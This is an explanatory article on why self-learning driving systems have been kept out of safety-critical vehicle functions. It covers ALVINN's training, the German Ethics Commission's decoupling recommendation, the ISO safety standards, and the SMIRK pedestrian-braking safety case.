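# Self-learning driving systems: why they were kept out of safety-critical functions, and how learned driving behaviour is verified

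## What a learned driving system is and what approving one means

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle under stated conditions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), that task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination. Some of this work happens within milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and some takes seconds, such as judging whether a gap in traffic is wide enough to enter.

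Engineers once wrote most driving software as explicit rules. They now train much of it on data, such as labelled camera images and recordings of people driving. A learned system acquires its behaviour from data during development and keeps that behaviour once in use. A self-learning system keeps changing its behaviour from experience while the vehicle is on the road. Almost all automated vehicles in service use learned systems, and developers and regulators have kept self-learning systems away from steering and brakes.

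### Where the learning sits

The four steps of driving are perception, interpretation, planning and action. The system first turns camera images, radar echoes and laser range readings (lidar) into objects with positions and speeds. It then interprets the scene, mostly by forecasting what other road users will do next. Finally, it plans a path and a speed and converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Suppose a cyclist ahead is approaching a parked van. The system detects the bicycle, the van and the distance between them, predicts that the cyclist will probably swerve around the van, plans to stay behind the cyclist, and brakes lightly.

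A modular system uses separate software for each step and defines what each module passes to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical chain, which runs from sensing and locating the vehicle on a map through detection, prediction and planning to control. Any of these modules can use trained networks alongside ordinary signal processing and hand-written logic. Perception is the natural place for them, since nobody has managed to write rules for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Modular systems are attractive because engineers can inspect what passes between modules. If the car failed to brake for a cyclist, they can check the log to see whether the detector missed the bicycle or the planner failed to account for it, then repair that module without rebuilding the rest.

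The hand-overs are also the weak point. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a team may tune its detector for a detection score that is only loosely related to good planning. The planner may also work from a late or simplified summary that lacks information from the original sensor data. Rules are also hard to write by hand for the "long tail" of rare situations, and engineers can keep adding special cases for years.

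An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained model that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or control commands. Developers train the whole model at once, so an error in the final steering leads to corrections in every layer, back to the one that receives the raw pixels. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network in that version replaced thousands of lines of C++ code.

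End-to-end models vary considerably, though. Many current ones still form maps, object lists or forecasts as intermediate steps, as Guan and colleagues stress. UniAD, an influential research system, performs detection, tracking, mapping and prediction inside a model that its developers organised around the final plan. An engineer can read some of these intermediate results, but much of what passes between the stages is learned in training.

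### Training a network to steer

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), one of the earliest end-to-end driving systems, is small enough to make its training easy to follow. From the late 1980s it steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its only task was to keep the van on the road.

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the version that learned from a human driver. The software shrinks each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and passes the 960 values to 960 input units. Each input unit connects to all five hidden units, and each hidden unit connects to all 30 output units, which form a row from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the next. That makes 4,950 weights (960 × 5 plus 5 × 30), which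 hold whatever the network has learned about roads. To steer, the computer runs the image through the network once, finds the most active output unit and takes the centre of mass of the activity around it as the steering direction. This can fall between two units, which allows finer corrections.

Nobody set the weights by hand. While a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, the computer treated the current image as the question and the person's steering as the right answer. The target for the output row was a smooth hump centred on the driver's direction, in which a unit at distance *d* from the correct position should reach the level

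*x* = e^(−*d*²/10)

If the right direction lies halfway between two units, the target is 0.98 for both, 0.80 for their outer neighbours and 0.54 for the next ones out. A target of this shape makes the task easier to learn, because slightly different views of the road require only slightly different outputs. Back-propagation, a standard training procedure for neural networks, compares the actual output with the target, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

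Training the network simply to copy the driver caused two problems. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network received no examples of how to get back from the edge. A long straight stretch also produced many nearly identical images in a row, which would make the network lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead.

To fix this, Pomerleau had the software shift each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and correct the steering answer to match. With the original, each image gave 15 examples. These went into a store of 200 road scenes, replacing the ten with the lowest error and five others chosen at random. The computer then trained the network once on the whole store and took the next image. After about 50 rounds, or roughly five minutes, the network could drive that road, including stretches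 it had not been trained on, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

The first version, described in *ALVINN*, shows even more clearly how much the outcome depends on the examples. Pomerleau trained it in 1988 on 1,200 computer-generated road images. The hidden units became templates for whole roads when all the roads in the set had the same width, but a typical hidden unit became a detector for a single road edge when the widths varied. He concluded that "the data, not the programmer" determines which features of the image matter. This saved months of programming, but it also meant that a network trained on synthetic roads with gentler curves than the test road had trouble at a sharp bend.

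### Learning before release and learning in use

The later version of ALVINN trained in a moving van, but only while a person steered. Once the network took over, the computer ran images through it without changing its parameters. This is offline learning, in which a network is trained and then frozen before it is used. A frozen model is a trained network whose parameters no longer change, so tests done before its release still apply to the software that later drives people.

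In online learning, training continues during use, and any new experience may alter the weights. New experience can then overwrite an old skill even though nothing in the machine has failed, as ALVINN's trouble with long straight roads shows on a small scale. Milder forms of adaptation have existed for years. For example, some automatic gearboxes adjust parameters within fixed limits, and the parameters are few enough that engineers can plausibly check the whole range before sale.

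Saying that cars "learn from the fleet" obscures whether the model learns on the road or only during development. In the cycle that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, developers first train a model to imitate competent human driving. They then refine it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, in this case wider safety margins, smoother motion and fewer human interventions. The rare situations for this second phase come from the fleet or from simulation. Cars on the road keep supplying selected recordings, which the developers use to retrain the model, and the company sends out the result as a new version. Each car's model stays fixed between releases, so its driving behaviour changes only when it receives a new version.

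Safety engineers treat learning during use as a separate problem. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, defines an AI model as anything that produces predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition includes ALVINN but excludes a program of fixed rules. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition but covers only systems trained offline, because those that learn at runtime represent "a whole additional category of challenges". It also notes the specification's warning that other requirements may apply to online retraining.

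### What "safe" means

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. No vehicle is free of risk, so the definition depends on which risks count as unreasonable. Under the standard, as Nolte and colleagues explain, that is judged by society's moral concepts. The European Commission instead considers the risk of a fully automated vehicle unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This comparison is easier to quantify, but the appeal to moral concepts leaves room for the view that a machine ought to drive more safely than the people it replaces.

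A driving system can be dangerous because something breaks, as when a camera goes dark or a computer crashes. It can also be dangerous because of a functional insufficiency, where every part works as built but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, the camera may deliver a clean picture of a pedestrian against a low sun, but the network does not detect her. EU law distinguishes functional safety, which covers malfunctions, from operational safety, which covers functional insufficiencies such as missed detections, disturbances such as fog, and foreseeable misuse. ALVINN's problem at the sharp bend was a functional insufficiency, because nothing had broken but the roads used for training had been too straight. Functional insufficiencies take up much of the safety work on learned software, because a network can compute exactly what its weights prescribe and still be wrong.

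Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that a system meeting them is safe in real use. ALVINN, a learned driving system from 1988, came within two output units of the correct answer on about 90% of new simulated images. If the requirement had been 90%, that test would have verified it, but only the van's slow drives along a 400-metre path through the woods were relevant to validation. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

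### How much depends on the software

The more harm an error can do, the stricter the proof must be. Systems that are not safety-relevant need the least strict proof, and makers already use machine learning in them. If the speech recognition in a car's infotainment unit mishears a song title, for example, the driver is only annoyed.

An error in a safety-relevant system can lead to harm, but only indirectly. For example, a program may suggest the wrong drug dose, but the anaesthetist decides whether to give it. When a diagnostic system misses a fault in a machine, the danger grows only if nobody finds the fault another way.

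An error in a safety-critical system endangers people directly, and how critical a driving system is depends on whether a human can step in. A congestion assistant steers and brakes in slow traffic while the driver watches, and its designers rely on the driver to correct it. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so it is among the most safety-critical systems, because any error it doesn't catch itself affects how the car drives.

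The grade depends on how the software is used, so the same software can move up the scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's FSD (Supervised) as able to carry out the entire driving task to a chosen destination, while the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take control instantly. It therefore has the same grade as the congestion assistant, although it can do more. When Tesla launched robotaxis with its end-to-end software in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it began with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote operators who could intervene. Without those people, the same network would need much stronger proof. Human correction is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because people supervise less well as automation takes over more of the work.

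### Who declares a vehicle fit for sale

The European Union (2024) defines type approval as a public authority's certification that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the legal requirements. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, issues no approvals, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026).

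Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency explains that a type approval covers only the specification on record, and means that production samples of that design will meet the standards. For a learned system, the design includes a particular frozen model. A retrained model is different software, so someone has to decide whether the existing approval still applies. With a self-learning car, someone would have to decide this again every time the car changed a weight in its model.

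## Why systems that learn in service were kept out of safety-critical functions

The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) argues that a car's learning after sale should be kept away from its steering and brakes. The argument is in section 11.3, part of a discussion of open problems that follows the report's 20 rules. Germany's transport minister had appointed the commission in 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen.

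### What the Commission recommended

The Ethics Commission distinguished self-learning systems from "learning systems", its term for learned systems such as software that identifies objects. Some self-learning systems were already in use in 2017, such as functions that adapt a car's dynamics to its driver. The Commission noted that each self-learning car updates its own "knowledge base", so cars that were identical when they left the factory would gradually become different.

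The members recommended that the law require the "decoupling" of self-learning systems from safety-critical functions. They did not define the term, but it most naturally means that nothing a car learns on the road may change how it detects obstacles, plans its path, steers or brakes.

This exclusion applies only "as long as there is not sufficient certainty" that self-learning systems can judge situations correctly and meet safety requirements. The members set no date or threshold, and they did not say who should decide when the certainty is sufficient. Under Rule 18, self-learning may be ethically acceptable to the extent that it makes driving safer, provided that it meets the safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle. Read together, the two passages place the burden of proof on whoever wants to put a self-learning system on the road.

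Until someone meets that burden, the Ethics Commission saw room for self-learning only in functions that do not directly affect safety. It suggested the interaction between car and driver, where software might analyse a person's driving style and adapt to it. It warned that this analysis produces data with other commercial uses, and it wanted the user to keep control of that data.

The boundary is not always clear. A comfort function might learn that its owner likes to follow the car ahead closely and shorten the gap, so a change made for comfort would reduce a safety margin. Whether such a function is decoupled depends on what its learning can ultimately affect, and section 11.3 contains no test for that.

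### From advice to law and standards

The Ethics Commission could only advise. In August 2017 Germany's federal government sent the commission's report to parliament with its own action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017). In the plan, the government welcomed the results and required self-learning systems to meet high safety standards, including protection against tampering, in functions relevant to vehicle control, but it did not repeat the call for decoupling.

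In 2021 Germany passed an act on autonomous driving, the first comprehensive national law on driverless vehicles within defined areas. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) compared it with the rules of the Ethics Commission, of which Lütge had been a member. They found that the act clearly borrows from those rules in putting human life above property, forbidding the weighing of people by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable, and requiring a car to stop safely by itself when it has to. They regard the act as a cautious first step that parliament will have to amend before private owners can use the technology widely.

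The ordinance that followed, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), matters more for a car that learns. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function needs an operating permit from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority. The authority must approve any later change to the vehicle before anyone uses it. If the vehicle no longer meets the conditions of its permit because of an unapproved change, the authority must revoke the permit, and can suspend it while investigating.

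The provision on changes does not mention learning, but a car that had rewritten part of its own driving network would be hard to describe as unchanged. The ordinance therefore uses an ordinary rule about modifications to come close to the exclusion that the Ethics Commission wanted, but without the Commission's "as long as" condition. A manufacturer might ask the authority to approve the learning procedure as part of the original design, but the wording does not make clear whether that would satisfy the rule.

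The rules for trials are less strict. Under the same Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr ordinance, a developer can get a test permit, normally for up to four years, and the authority can waive many of the usual requirements. But a reliable driver or an on-site supervisor must watch the vehicle at all times and be able to override it. A self-learning system could in principle gather experience on public roads this way, with a person present to correct it.

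Engineers were wary of software that alters itself well before 2017. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, grades programming techniques against four levels of safety integrity, the fourth being the strictest. At levels two to four, its 2010 edition marks as "not recommended" both artificial intelligence used to correct faults and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself on the remaining hardware after a failure. A developer who uses either is expected to justify the choice to the safety assessor.

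Both entries concern only systems that respond to a fault by changing what they do. They do not cover an object detector with fixed weights, so they do not ban neural networks in general. Carmakers in any case mainly follow ISO 26262, and how well that standard fits trained software is a separate problem.

### The argument, premise by premise

**Approval rests on evidence about one version.** A network computes an output *f*(*x*, *w*) from an input *x*, such as a camera image, and a set of weights *w*. If a manufacturer tests the network with weights *w*₀, the results describe *f*(*x*, *w*₀). They apply to the cars on the road because those cars also run *w*₀. Henning Kagermann, who chaired the Ethics Commission's working group on responsibility for software, described this arrangement in the June 2017 slides *Autonome Systeme in Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (Deutscher Ethikrat). In his description,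 learning systems get one release per vehicle type, all vehicles of a type carry an identical network, and developers periodically retrain and retest it.

**Learning in use replaces that version.** After each learning step the car runs new weights:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is the latest experience and *U* is the learning rule. The tests of *w*₀ are evidence about *w*ₜ only if someone can show that *U* keeps the car's behaviour close to what the testers saw, whatever the car experiences on the road. Engineers can plausibly show this for an adaptive gearbox. A large network is different because it uses the same weights in many situations, which is why learning on a long straight stretch could spoil ALVINN's handling of curves.

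**Each car ends up with a different model.** A fleet of 10,000 cars that each update themselves once a day would produce 3.65 million versions a year, or about seven a minute. Even if approving a version took only one hour of testing, the fleet would need 10,000 hours of testing every day. If each car drove 300 kilometres a day, each version would gather only 300 kilometres of road evidence before being replaced, whereas the same fleet running one frozen model would gather three million kilometres a day on that model.

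Most of those 3.65 million versions would probably behave almost identically, but finding the few that do not would require some check on all of them. In a uniform fleet, a mistake in the common software affects every car at once, but engineers who find it can correct it everywhere. A mistake that one car has learned by itself may exist nowhere else, and an investigator would first have to recover the exact weights that the car was using at the moment of the crash.

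Cars could also pool what they learn, with the whole fleet moving to the same new version every night. That would cut the number of versions from 3.65 million a year to 365, and evidence from different cars could be combined again. But anything one car learned wrongly could also reach the other 9,999 by morning. Divergence between cars is the easiest premise to remove by engineering, and the case for exclusion would hold without it.

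During development, engineers see the result of a training run before any passenger does and can discard it. When a driverless car learns in service, the new behaviour takes effect with no one in a position to reject it. Because the car learns on public roads, other people can also influence what it learns, by accident or on purpose. The Ethics Commission did not discuss deliberate influence of this kind in section 11.3, but under its rule 14 automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not do enough harm to shatter public confidence in road transport.

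Responsibility is also harder to assign. The members asked who is ultimately accountable for a self-learning system, but section 11.3 gives no answer. Their general rules move accountability from the motorist to manufacturers and operators, who must keep monitoring and improving the systems they have delivered. A manufacturer can take on this responsibility for a version it built and tested, but with self-learning cars it would be accountable for behaviour it had never examined.

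**The car has no accepted measure by which to judge itself.** A vehicle that learns has to score its own driving, and a vehicle that checks its own updates needs a standard to check them against. Crashes are the obvious measure, but they are rare in a good system and a poor thing to learn from, since the point is to avoid them. Engineers therefore use substitutes. One is hard braking, for instance above 0.7 g, yet a stationary car can be in great danger without braking at all. Another is the time to collision:

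TTC = *x* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Time to collision is the gap *x* to the vehicle ahead divided by the difference between the follower's speed *v*₁ and the leader's speed *v*₂. It is the time until contact if neither changes speed.

Suppose a car follows another five metres behind, both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The closing speed is zero, so dividing the gap by it gives an infinite time to collision. By this measure the follower is perfectly safe, even though the cars would collide after 1.4 seconds if the leader braked at 5 metres per second squared and the follower did not react. A car that learned to keep its time to collision high would gain nothing by dropping back.

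Time headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed, makes the danger in this case clear because it is only 0.17 seconds. But it doesn't measure the risk from crossing or oncoming traffic. When two cars pass in opposite directions, a simple projection of their paths shows no conflict because each is in its own lane, but the other driver may drift across the line. To account for that, the car has to estimate a range of possible movements for everyone nearby, the probability that any of them ends in a collision, and how severe the collision would be.

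Methods for parts of this calculation existed when the Ethics Commission met, but they left out factors such as weather or sensor errors, and no validated method combined probability with severity. The Commission wanted automated functions to be statistically safer than human drivers, but it also left open how much safer they should be and which methods could show this reliably.

### Learning at other points in a vehicle's life

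The premises apply to learning during operation but are weaker or absent at other stages. In research, trained test drivers or a closed site make mistakes tolerable, so a team can let a network learn freely without first proving it safe. The main difficulty there is knowing whether results from a few test drives carry over to ordinary traffic.

During development, engineers can check a model before they freeze it. Learning in service is attractive because it adds data that development lacked, on the actual roads, the actual users and how the particular car behaves as it ages. But the earlier safeguards are gone, because there is no test driver and no engineer checks what the system has learned before it changes how the car behaves.

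A manufacturer can retrain the software on fleet recordings, check the new version and install it when cars are serviced. This uses the same driving experience, but the delay is longer, and personal data leave the vehicle, so the data must be kept private and protected against hacking. Another issue is what happens to anything a car has learned about its owner when the car is passed on to someone else. A preference for gentle braking should presumably follow the person to the next car, and software can be copied far more easily than a human skill.

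The Ethics Commission also proposed using road experience without changing the weights. Manufacturers would report situations that their cars had misread to a neutral body, which would keep a central catalogue of scenarios for testing automated driving functions. If one car narrowly missed a fallen ladder, every manufacturer's next version could then be tested on that situation. The Bundesregierung took up this idea more readily than decoupling, and promised in its plan to develop the catalogue.

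### Freezing removes change, not opacity

Engineers often defend the frozen model as time-invariant, meaning that the same input gives the same output whenever it arrives. They argue that the established methods of verification and validation therefore still apply.

The claim is right that a frozen network's behaviour is repeatable. If the network misses a pedestrian in a recorded scene, it will miss her again when engineers replay the recording, so they can reproduce the failure, train a new version and check whether the failure has gone. Many driving models use earlier camera frames, so the replayed input has to include them. Results from different cars also describe the same network. A self-learning system has these advantages only if someone stores every state it passes through.

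Tests can also cover only a tiny fraction of the images a driving network could receive. Even if each of the 960 pixels in ALVINN's small camera image could only be black or white, there would be 2⁹⁶⁰ possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 289 zeros, and a modern camera produces far larger images. With ordinary software, engineers can test far fewer inputs by reading the code and finding groups of inputs that it handles in the same way. They can do much the same with a small decision tree, whose branches a person can follow. A neural network has no comparable list of cases, so a correct result on one image is weaker evidence about the next.

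Engineers can address this by splitting the task among smaller models that experts can interpret, comparing the network with a simpler reference solution, or limiting the range of its outputs and how quickly they may change. Each remedy sacrifices some of the network's advantages. For example, a hard limit on steering angle prevents some absurd commands but may also prevent a swerve that would save someone's life.

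A frozen model is time-invariant, but the conditions it operates in change. Cities redesign junctions, new kinds of scooter appear, and lenses get scratched. The model can become less safe as its inputs stop resembling its training data. A self-learning system might adapt to some of these changes, so freezing a model also carries a safety risk.

These points don't justify allowing self-learning systems in safety-critical functions, because a system that learns in service is as opaque as a frozen network and also keeps changing. But they do limit the argument for exclusion. When the Ethics Commission reported, validating even a frozen driving system was an unsolved problem. Freezing a model therefore helps by keeping it unchanged long enough for people to try to validate it, though a frozen model can fail validation as badly as any other.

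### Human drivers also learn without re-examination

After passing their test, drivers go on learning alone for decades, and nobody re-examines them after each new experience. Police occasionally check their speed, other road users report dangerous driving, and a crash may bring them before a court. On the whole this works. Accidents per kilometre fall until drivers are somewhere between 40 and 50, partly because they gain experience. It therefore seems inconsistent to forbid machines to learn on the road when society accepts it from people.

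In a comparable system for cars, each car could immediately adopt what it learned, and the police, other drivers or a special authority would later identify the cars that had learned bad behaviour. This would remove most of the burden of checking in advance, but untested behaviour would already be on the road when the first complaint came in.

The comparison holds better than critics of self-learning tend to admit, since a driving test also samples only a tiny part of what a driver will face. Examiners can accept such a small sample because they know a great deal about the candidate that they never test. She has spent years among people, knows what a child chasing a ball is likely to do, and wants to stay safe herself. Examiners also know how people learn, and that an hour on a straight motorway will not erase her ability to take a bend. No one has comparable grounds for trusting an arbitrary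 network after an arbitrary week of training.

Learning on the road also causes extra crashes, which harm novice drivers and the people around them. Society accepts this partly because people cannot become experienced drivers any other way. A manufacturer, however, can train a network on recorded and simulated mistakes before anyone rides in the car. The Ethics Commission also set a stricter standard for machines. Under its rule 2, the state may license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human driving. A car that was dangerous while it learned would struggle to meet that standard.

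Even people are allowed to learn alone only in stages. Germany lets 17-year-olds drive only with an experienced companion beside them. The test permits in the 2022 ordinance give a learning machine roughly the same status. The analogy between human and machine learners supports such supervised trials better than release to the public.

### Could the exclusion cost lives?

One objection is that if cars that learned in service would crash less, keeping them from learning allows avoidable deaths. The Ethics Commission's own rules support this objection. They permit automated driving despite residual risks if the overall balance is positive, and under rule 6 its introduction may even be ethically required where it can reduce harm. It would be odd to apply this reasoning to automation in general but not to one way of improving it.

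Cars can still benefit from experience without self-learning systems, because manufacturers can retrain the software between releases. The main drawback of excluding these systems is that improvements arrive later. As a rough example, suppose the fleet of 10,000 cars drives 1.1 billion kilometres a year with four fatal crashes per billion kilometres, and something learned on the road would lower that rate to three. If testing holds back the new version for three months, the delay would lead to about 0.27 additional fatal crashes on average.

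If changes were instead applied to the fleet immediately, a harmful one might double the rate from four to eight and go unnoticed for the same three months. It would cause 1.1 additional fatal crashes, four times as many as the delay would have. With these figures, immediate learning breaks even only if at least four changes in five are improvements. The figures are invented, and different ones would change that threshold. Immediate learning would be safer if the gains were large and harmful changes were rare or quickly caught. Determining whether this is so requires measuring how often changes are harmful and how harmful they are, and the Ethics Commission found that this evidence was missing.

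Even with fast retraining, a central release cannot easily respond to a hazard that appeared on one street this morning, or to the way one car's sensors have aged. In such cases, a car that adapts on the spot may be safer than one that waits for an update, and rule 18 would allow it once its developers could show the safety gain. The Ethics Commission left to others the technical question of how they might show it, for instance by limiting what the car can learn or checking each change before use.

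## Stating what the learned component must do: requirements, data and the safety case

Freezing a network gives engineers a fixed object to check, but they also need something to check it against. For ordinary software, this is the specification, which states what each part must do. Nobody has a complete specification for a pedestrian detector. That is why engineers train a network to do the job, but they still lack a complete specification when they have to show that the network works.

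### The missing specification

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, arranges development in a V. Engineers work down the left side, turning hazards into safety goals and then into requirements for the system, the software architecture and each software unit. They then work up the right side, testing each level against the requirements opposite it. They also give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require stricter methods.

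Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined where a trained component breaks this scheme. The most serious break is at the bottom of the V, where a training set replaces the specification. The set can hold only some of the inputs the car will meet, and dangerous cases are often rare in it. Training doesn't count as verification either, because developers fit the network to the examples, so its agreement with them proves little. Salay and his colleagues thought a full specification might be impossible in principle, since people recognise categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples. Partial rules still help. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet, software can discard any detection of a taller one.

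Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 75 software techniques in the standard's part on software, 34 of which apply to single units. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to a trained network. For example, the rule against using a variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a set of weights. Others, such as testing boundary values, applied unchanged. They proposed that the standard state the intent of each technique, so that developers could achieve it by other means.

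They advised against end-to-end systems because retraining can arbitrarily change the internal structure of a large network, leaving an assessor no stable parts to examine. Parts of the industry have since adopted end-to-end systems, as Tesla did in 2024. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, but only for components that learn from labelled examples.

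### What newer standards add

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with functional insufficiencies under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to Simkin (2021), these can be insufficiencies in the specification, for instance if nobody required the car to expect people behind parked vans, or in performance, as when the detector misses someone in plain view. Developers test the hazardous scenarios they know of, search for unknown ones, and modify the function if too much risk remains.

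ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extended both standards to AI in production road vehicles. It sets no general pass mark, because uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too quickly. Developers instead have to build a safety argument for their own project and carry out the hazard analysis under the vehicle-level standards. By February 2026, ISO had marked the document for revision. ISO/TS 5083 followed in 2025 and covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

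These standards are poorly suited to a car that learns after release. In the V-model of ISO 26262, engineers specify a behaviour and then verify it, so behaviour learned later has no specification to be verified against. Under ISO 21448, developers return to the analysis and the tests when the function changes. Besides its warning about online retraining, ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining in general, which ISO groups with re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. The same presumably applies under ISO/TS 5083, through Annex B.

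*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists "continuous learning and adaptation based on real-world data" as part of the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle. Given the clause on retraining, the phrase is better read as describing the developer's cycle of collecting recordings and releasing checked versions than as permission for cars to train themselves.

### From a hazard to a number

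The standards leave developers to work out the details, which they rarely publish. An exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues released its code, data and complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022).

A human drives the simulated car, and SMIRK controls only the brakes. A radar tracks objects ahead. When one is less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares the image with the training data, and SMIRK brakes at full power only if they are similar enough. The developers call this check a safety cage. The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less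 than 15 km/h.

The team began with a workshop that identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, who could die, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the team called ghost braking. This can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. Braking whenever detection is uncertain is therefore not necessarily safer.

The team set one goal for the vehicle based on these hazards: SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses missed pedestrians, and the "only if" addresses ghost braking. The component must therefore identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is under four seconds, and reject objects unlike the training data.

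No trained network gets every image right, so a requirement to detect "all" pedestrians needs measurable error limits. At 70 km/h the car covers 19.4 metres per second, or 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the team's range of 80 metres. Within that range the network has to find pedestrians with 93% accuracy and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images. Within 50 metres it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 24 metres to stop, so a few late detections are tolerable.

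A long run of misses is not, and a limit on single images cannot rule one out. The camera delivers ten images a second. Ten misses scattered over a minute cost a tenth of a second each, but ten in a row cost a full second, or 19 metres at top speed. The team therefore added a rule for consecutive frames: in 99% of all sequences of five images, the network may miss the pedestrian at most once. This is stricter than it looks. If each image carried an independent 7% risk of a miss, the share of sequences with two or more misses would be

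1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 4%

A network that only just met the limit for single images would fail the rule for sequences.

It is not obvious how to apply such numbers to an end-to-end system, because it does not have to output a detection such as "pedestrian at 60 metres". Its developers can set requirements for the driving itself, such as stopping short of a person in the road, or for any intermediate results the model exposes.

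### Requirements for the data

The data largely determine what a network learns, so the team wrote requirements for them too. The data had to be relevant, with images of a road like the one in the ODD, taken from the car's own camera position. They had to be complete, covering every distance from 10 to 100 metres, every viewing angle and partly hidden people. They also had to be balanced by sex and age, and accurately labelled, with a box around each pedestrian that contained the whole person and was no more than 10% too large in any dimension. A matrix linked these requirements to the ones for the network, so that an assessor could trace a failure back to the data meant to prevent it.

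The team ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios, 4,928 in all, and compared the mix of figures with Swedish accident records. Men make up 57% of the pedestrians killed in Sweden, but the team raised the share of women in the data to 50% to reduce a possible bias.

It then divided the data by figure. Three adults went into the development set, two others into a set for internal tests, and the last three, a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker, into a verification set that the network's developers never used. Engineers from a different company ran the final tests. On the verification set Borg and colleagues report these results:

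| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

### Building the safety case

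A safety case needs both test results and an argument for what they prove. It starts from a claim, such as "the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements in this ODD". The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The case also has to state its context and its assumptions, which are the things it takes as true without proof.

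SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages: fixing the scope, setting the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and integrating it into the whole system. Each stage ends with its own argument, and the six stages together require 34 documents, from the description of the ODD to a log of known errors. The developers used testing as evidence for SMIRK's network, though AMLAS also accepts formal proof. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies the same idea to whole autonomous vehicles. It requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, but does not prescribe a technology.

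A safety case can be reviewed from the top down or from the bottom up. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Waymo does both. Its reviewers ask whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the large one, then work up from the evidence to check that it is sound and represents the conditions in which the cars will drive. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 shows a related technique, in which developers attach a separate justification to an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence that a sceptic might doubt.

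The assumptions deserve particular suspicion. SMIRK's case assumes that the team derived the component's requirements correctly from the vehicle's goal. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, yet it hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these collisions, the detector did everything required of it, but the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her.

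### What a reviewer would find in SMIRK

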